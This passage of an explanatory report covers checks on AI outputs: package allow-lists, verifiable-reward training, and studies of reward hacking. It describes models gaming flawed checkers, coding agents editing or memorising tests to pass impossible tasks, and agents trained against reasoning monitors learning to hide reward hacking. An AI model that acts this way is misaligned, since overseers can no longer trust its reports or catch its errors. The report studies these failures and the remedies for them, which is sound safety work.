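| Saved copy of the registry | Refused if registered after the copy | Refused until the next copy |
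| Vetted list | Refused unless the reviewer is fooled | Refused until reviewed |

Vetting limits how many packages an approved list can cover. If a review took ten minutes, the 150,000 names added to PyPI would take 25,000 hours, or about 14 people working for a year. A company can instead review only the packages that its programmers ask for. A list of 10,000 packages would include about 1% of the names on PyPI but would meet far more than 1% of requests, because most programmers use the same popular packages. The list would wrongly reject packages mainly for people doing unusual work.

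The list also delays updates. A package can receive a malicious update after it has been reviewed, so the list has to specify approved versions as well as names. Spracklen and colleagues recommend recording a hash, a short code computed from a package's contents, so that the installer rejects any version that differs from the approved one. But the installer will also reject an urgent security fix until someone reviews it. An attacker can also fool reviewers by writing convincing documentation for a malicious package.

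Internal fixes can reduce how often a model recommends a malicious package that the list wrongly accepts. If the 88% reduction from Adaptive Unlearning applied to such names, the model would recommend them about an eighth as often. The training would have to happen before the attacker registered the names, or use a list that left them out.

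## Using the external check as a training reward

Adaptive Unlearning looks up the package names in a model's answers and trains the model on the results. It is one use of a general method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an outside check, rather than a model of people's preferences, scores each answer. A common version works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to one prompt.
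2. The check gives each answer a reward r, often 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
3. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable, in proportion to

(r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

If only one of four answers passes, it gets a value of 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. If all four pass or all four fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

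After training, the model usually answers users without the check, so it has to generalise from the answers that the check scored.

### Rewarding answers that contain no errors

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used an external check as a training reward to reduce false statements. Their binary retrieval-augmented reward is 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between the answer and a set of web documents, and 0 otherwise.

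The researchers gathered the evidence before training. They took prompts that called for facts from a collection of real chatbot conversations, ran a Google search based on an existing answer to each, and saved up to ten web pages per prompt. During training, a search program picked the eight most relevant passages for each new answer, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, compared the whole answer with them in one pass. This made training two to four times as fast as it was when each claim was checked separately.

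The reward is all or nothing because partial credit is easy to exploit. Suppose a graded reward is the share of claims that the documents support. An answer with nine supported claims and one false one scores 0.9. Adding ten supported but irrelevant facts raises the score to 0.95 without removing the false claim. Under the binary reward, both answers score 0. Chen and colleagues found that training on a graded reward led to vaguer answers and irrelevant facts.

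The table gives their results for Qwen3-8B. AlpacaEval, one of the ten skill tests in the last column, uses a model judge to rate the general quality of replies.

| | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | Average of ten skill tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Preference tuning (DPO) | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Graded reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
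| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

The graded reward did almost as well on long answers, but it made the model's replies much worse in general. The binary reward largely avoided this. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

On short questions, the model mainly learned to abstain. It declined to answer 55.2% of PopQA, a set of factual questions, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When the prompt required an answer, accuracy was about the same as before training, so the model had not learned new facts.

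Answering never scores higher than abstaining under this reward, because "I don't know" contradicts nothing and scores 1. A model with a 90% chance of being right earns 0.9 on average by answering and 1 by abstaining. The model still gives correct answers because the KL penalty discourages large changes from the original model. When Chen and colleagues set the penalty too low, the model began to give short, uninformative answers.

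The reward also depends on the saved pages. It accepts any falsehood that they don't contradict, and it can penalise a correct answer if a page is wrong. An attacker who planted a page before the developer saved it could influence the model long after the page disappeared from the web.

### Rewarding citations that exist

A small Stanford student project tried a simpler check. Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer medical questions with references, which a program looked up in two scholarly databases. The reward was

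(real − 2 × fabricated) / all references − 0.1 × share of sentences without a citation

or −1 if the answer cited nothing. The share of fabricated references fell from 85.5% to 76.7% after 750 training steps, then rose to 79.7% by step 1,479. Goyal calls the later rise statistically mild, and the project used one training run per setting and 40 test questions. An untrained model with 70 billion parameters fabricated 68.5%.

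The reward had a loophole that the model didn't learn to exploit. If we ignore the small last term, citing references scores better than citing none only if more than a third of them are real. The model's average reward was −1.56 at the start of training and −1.31 at its best, so it would have scored higher by citing nothing.

The check also accepted real papers that were irrelevant to the question. When asked how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the trained model cited better-known papers on anxiety and epilepsy.

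Training and lookup work better together here. If the same program removed fabricated references from finished answers, the original model would have about 1.0 real reference left per answer and the trained model about 1.8.

### Why optimisation weakens a check

A check that works on ordinary answers can fail on answers from a model trained to pass it. Suppose that before training, 20% of answers are right and pass, 2% are wrong but pass, and 78% are wrong and fail. The check misses only 2 of every 80 wrong answers. Each round of training doubles the weight of passing answers relative to failing ones.

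If both kinds of passing answer are equally easy to learn, their ratio stays at ten to one as the failures disappear. Suppose instead that the 2% come from a trick that works on any question, while learning the right answer to one question doesn't help with the next. The trick passes every time, but an honest attempt at a new question still passes only 20 times in 98, so each round of training makes the trick more common.

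| | Right | Wrong but passes | Wrong and fails | Share of errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 2% | 78% | 2.5% |
| Ten rounds, both learned equally well | 90.6% | 9.1% | 0.3% | 96% |
| Ten rounds, only the trick carries over | 4.8% | 76.5% | 18.7% | 80% |

In the second row, training greatly improved the model, but the same check would catch almost none of its remaining errors. In the third row, the pass rate rose from 22% to 81% while accuracy fell from 20% to under 5%. Training affects the check much as an adversary would, because it concentrates the model's output on whatever the check accepts.

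In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added faults to a perfect checker for arithmetic problems, with both good and bad results. With the perfect checker, the model reached 85.6% accuracy, according to *Checking the Checkers*. When the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the word was "python", accuracy collapsed to 0.6%. The "Certainly" model wrote the word and then mostly reasoned correctly, but the "python" model wrote imitation code and made up the code's output.

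The checker's initial error rate did not reliably predict how much harm it caused. In another test, Egashira and colleagues made the checker accept wrong answers close to the correct number. A checker that accepted such answers on only one side of the correct number caused more harm than one that accepted them on both sides, even though it accepted fewer wrong answers at the start.

Random errors in the check are less dangerous than exploitable ones because the model can't learn to trigger them. They multiply the training signal by roughly 1 minus the miss rate minus the false rejection rate, which mostly slows learning. *Checking the Checkers*, which surveys 58 studies, describes one in which researchers reversed the reward on 40% of questions. The model's final mathematics score was 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without the errors. In another study, a model trained against a judge with an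 exploitable weakness ended up writing only "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so the evidence comes from a narrow range of models.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, directly measured the divergence between the reward from a flawed check and the true score. They trained 4-billion-parameter models to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. A program could compute exactly which features of the request mattered, so they recorded the true score alongside the reward.

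One flawed check tested only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. Citing more features could never lower the check's score, so the model padded its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three mattered. The check's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score instead raised the true score to an average of 0.871. The flawed check did harm in all ten repetitions, but by varying amounts, and three of the effects were within the range of chance.

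Weak tests don't always do this much damage. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models on the same short Python problems with two sets of tests, one averaging about 3 tests per problem and the other about 105. For the main model, the weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. After 400 steps, though, the two versions differed by only 0.20 points on new problems, and wrong programs that passed had not become more common.

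The difference probably depends on whether the same trick works on every problem. In Zhang's experiment, the weak tests accepted different wrong programs for different problems, so learning to cheat on one problem did little to help a model cheat on the next. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

### Passing tests without doing the task

Coding agents have more ways to exploit a check, because they can often read or edit the tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) points out that tests usually examine only the final code. An agent that finds the original developers' fix online gets the same reward as one that solves the problem.

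In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models take such shortcuts by changing the tests in coding benchmarks to contradict the task descriptions. They told the models to follow the description and to stop if the tests were wrong, so a model could pass only by breaking the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks in one version of SWE-bench, but only 2.9% in a version of LiveCodeBench, whose problems are smaller and self-contained.

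Newer models still do this. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of an Anthropic system card, gives rates on a different set of impossible coding problems. Claude Mythos Preview gamed 37.5% of them, and 20.0% when the prompt told it not to. Claude Opus 4.6 gamed 45.0%, and 37.5% with that instruction. These tests were run on finished models, so they don't show how much of the behaviour comes from training on test results.

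*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used 30 tasks that were possible to complete, ranging from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. Agents could see tests of each feature by itself, while hidden tests combined the features. All the models did almost perfectly on the visible tests, but the gap between visible and hidden scores grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs.

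Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is too strong. Combining features is harder than building them one at a time, so agents can fail without cheating. Weaker models also had larger gaps, as we would expect if many of the failures were genuine mistakes. The gap is better evidence of how much visible tests overstate software quality than of how often agents cheat.

### When the remaining errors are harder to see

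Even a reward based on correct answers can make later checks by people less effective, because training may remove obvious errors faster than subtle ones. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (Pang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studied this in models that answer questions about images. Five volunteers each had 20 seconds to judge each source item. An error counted as obvious if at least four of the five judged it correctly, and as elusive if at most two did, or if three did but typically took more than 12 seconds.

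The researchers then trained the image model LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, rewarding it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose from 60.7% to 77.3%. Training removed 58% of its errors on the questions with obvious errors but only 36% on those with elusive ones. In a separate test, ten people checked image descriptions without knowing which model had written them. They detected 70% of the original model's errors and 60% of the trained model's.

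Pang and colleagues also trained a version with a larger penalty for wrong answers to questions that people had found hard to judge. This version was 79.0% accurate, and people detected 77.2% of its errors. The method costs more than a reward based on an answer key because it needs human judgements for the training questions.

The test used only 100 errors per model, so chance could explain some of the drop from 70% to 60%. Even if reviewers do catch a smaller share of errors after ordinary training, fewer may go unnoticed overall because the model makes fewer errors. If the detection rates for descriptions also applied to the questions, unnoticed errors would fall from 11.8% of answers to 9.1% with ordinary training and to 4.8% with the modified reward.

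Training can teach a model to hide misconduct as well as mistakes. Pang and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Baker and colleagues that training agents against a monitor that reads their written reasoning can improve their performance but also teach them to hide reward hacking from the monitor.

### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to train against one check and keep a different one for deployment. In the second row of the earlier example, the training check would miss 96% of the remaining errors. A separate check that missed 5% of them would cut the share of outputs that reach users as wrong answers from 9.1% to about 0.5%.

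The developer has to build and maintain both checks, and the deployment check delays every use and rejects some good outputs. If the developer keeps the better check for deployment, the model learns from the worse one. The two checks also have to make different mistakes, so a second model judge may add little. If the developer repeatedly picks the training run that does best on the deployment check, that check gradually becomes a training target too.

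Using separate checks for training and for the final output matters less when a check misses almost no errors that a model could exploit. For example, a developer can train against Lean's kernel and use it again on the finished proofs. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statements match what was intended, because training could favour proofs of statements that are too easy.

Held-out tests can reveal that a model has learned only to pass the visible ones, but an agent can't use them to debug its work. When Zhong and colleagues hid all the tests, cheating fell to nearly zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored performance on those tasks. Read-only access stopped agents from editing the tests, but not from writing code that recognised particular test inputs.

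A developer can also look for weak tests before training. Zhang sampled 16 answers per problem from the untrained model and ran them against both sets of tests. The problems where wrong answers passed were largely the ones where training later rewarded wrong programs (a rank correlation of 0.80). This check takes little compute, but it needs a stronger set of tests for comparison and can't find tricks that the model hasn't yet tried.

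Stopping training early limits how long the model can exploit a weakness in the check. Chen and colleagues stopped if the model's score on any skill test fell by more than 10%, and Goyal recommends stopping at the point of highest reward. The developer gives up any later improvement and has to run regular tests. The reward from a flawed check can't show when to stop, since it may keep rising while the model gets worse. Stopping early also doesn't help much if the model has already learned to exploit the weakness. In the arithmetic experiment with answers close to the correct number, the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50 of 500.

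When a perfect check exists but is expensive, the developer can use it for only some of the training steps. Egashira and colleagues found that using it on one step in ten mostly repaired the runs that had levelled off, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. If the perfect check costs 20 times as much as the flawed one, checking becomes 2.9 times as expensive on the first schedule and 10.5 times on the second, compared with using the flawed check alone. In most cases the model still learned to trigger the flawed check's errors, but it also reasoned correctly. The flawed check then accepted everything, so it would have been useless for testing the finished model.
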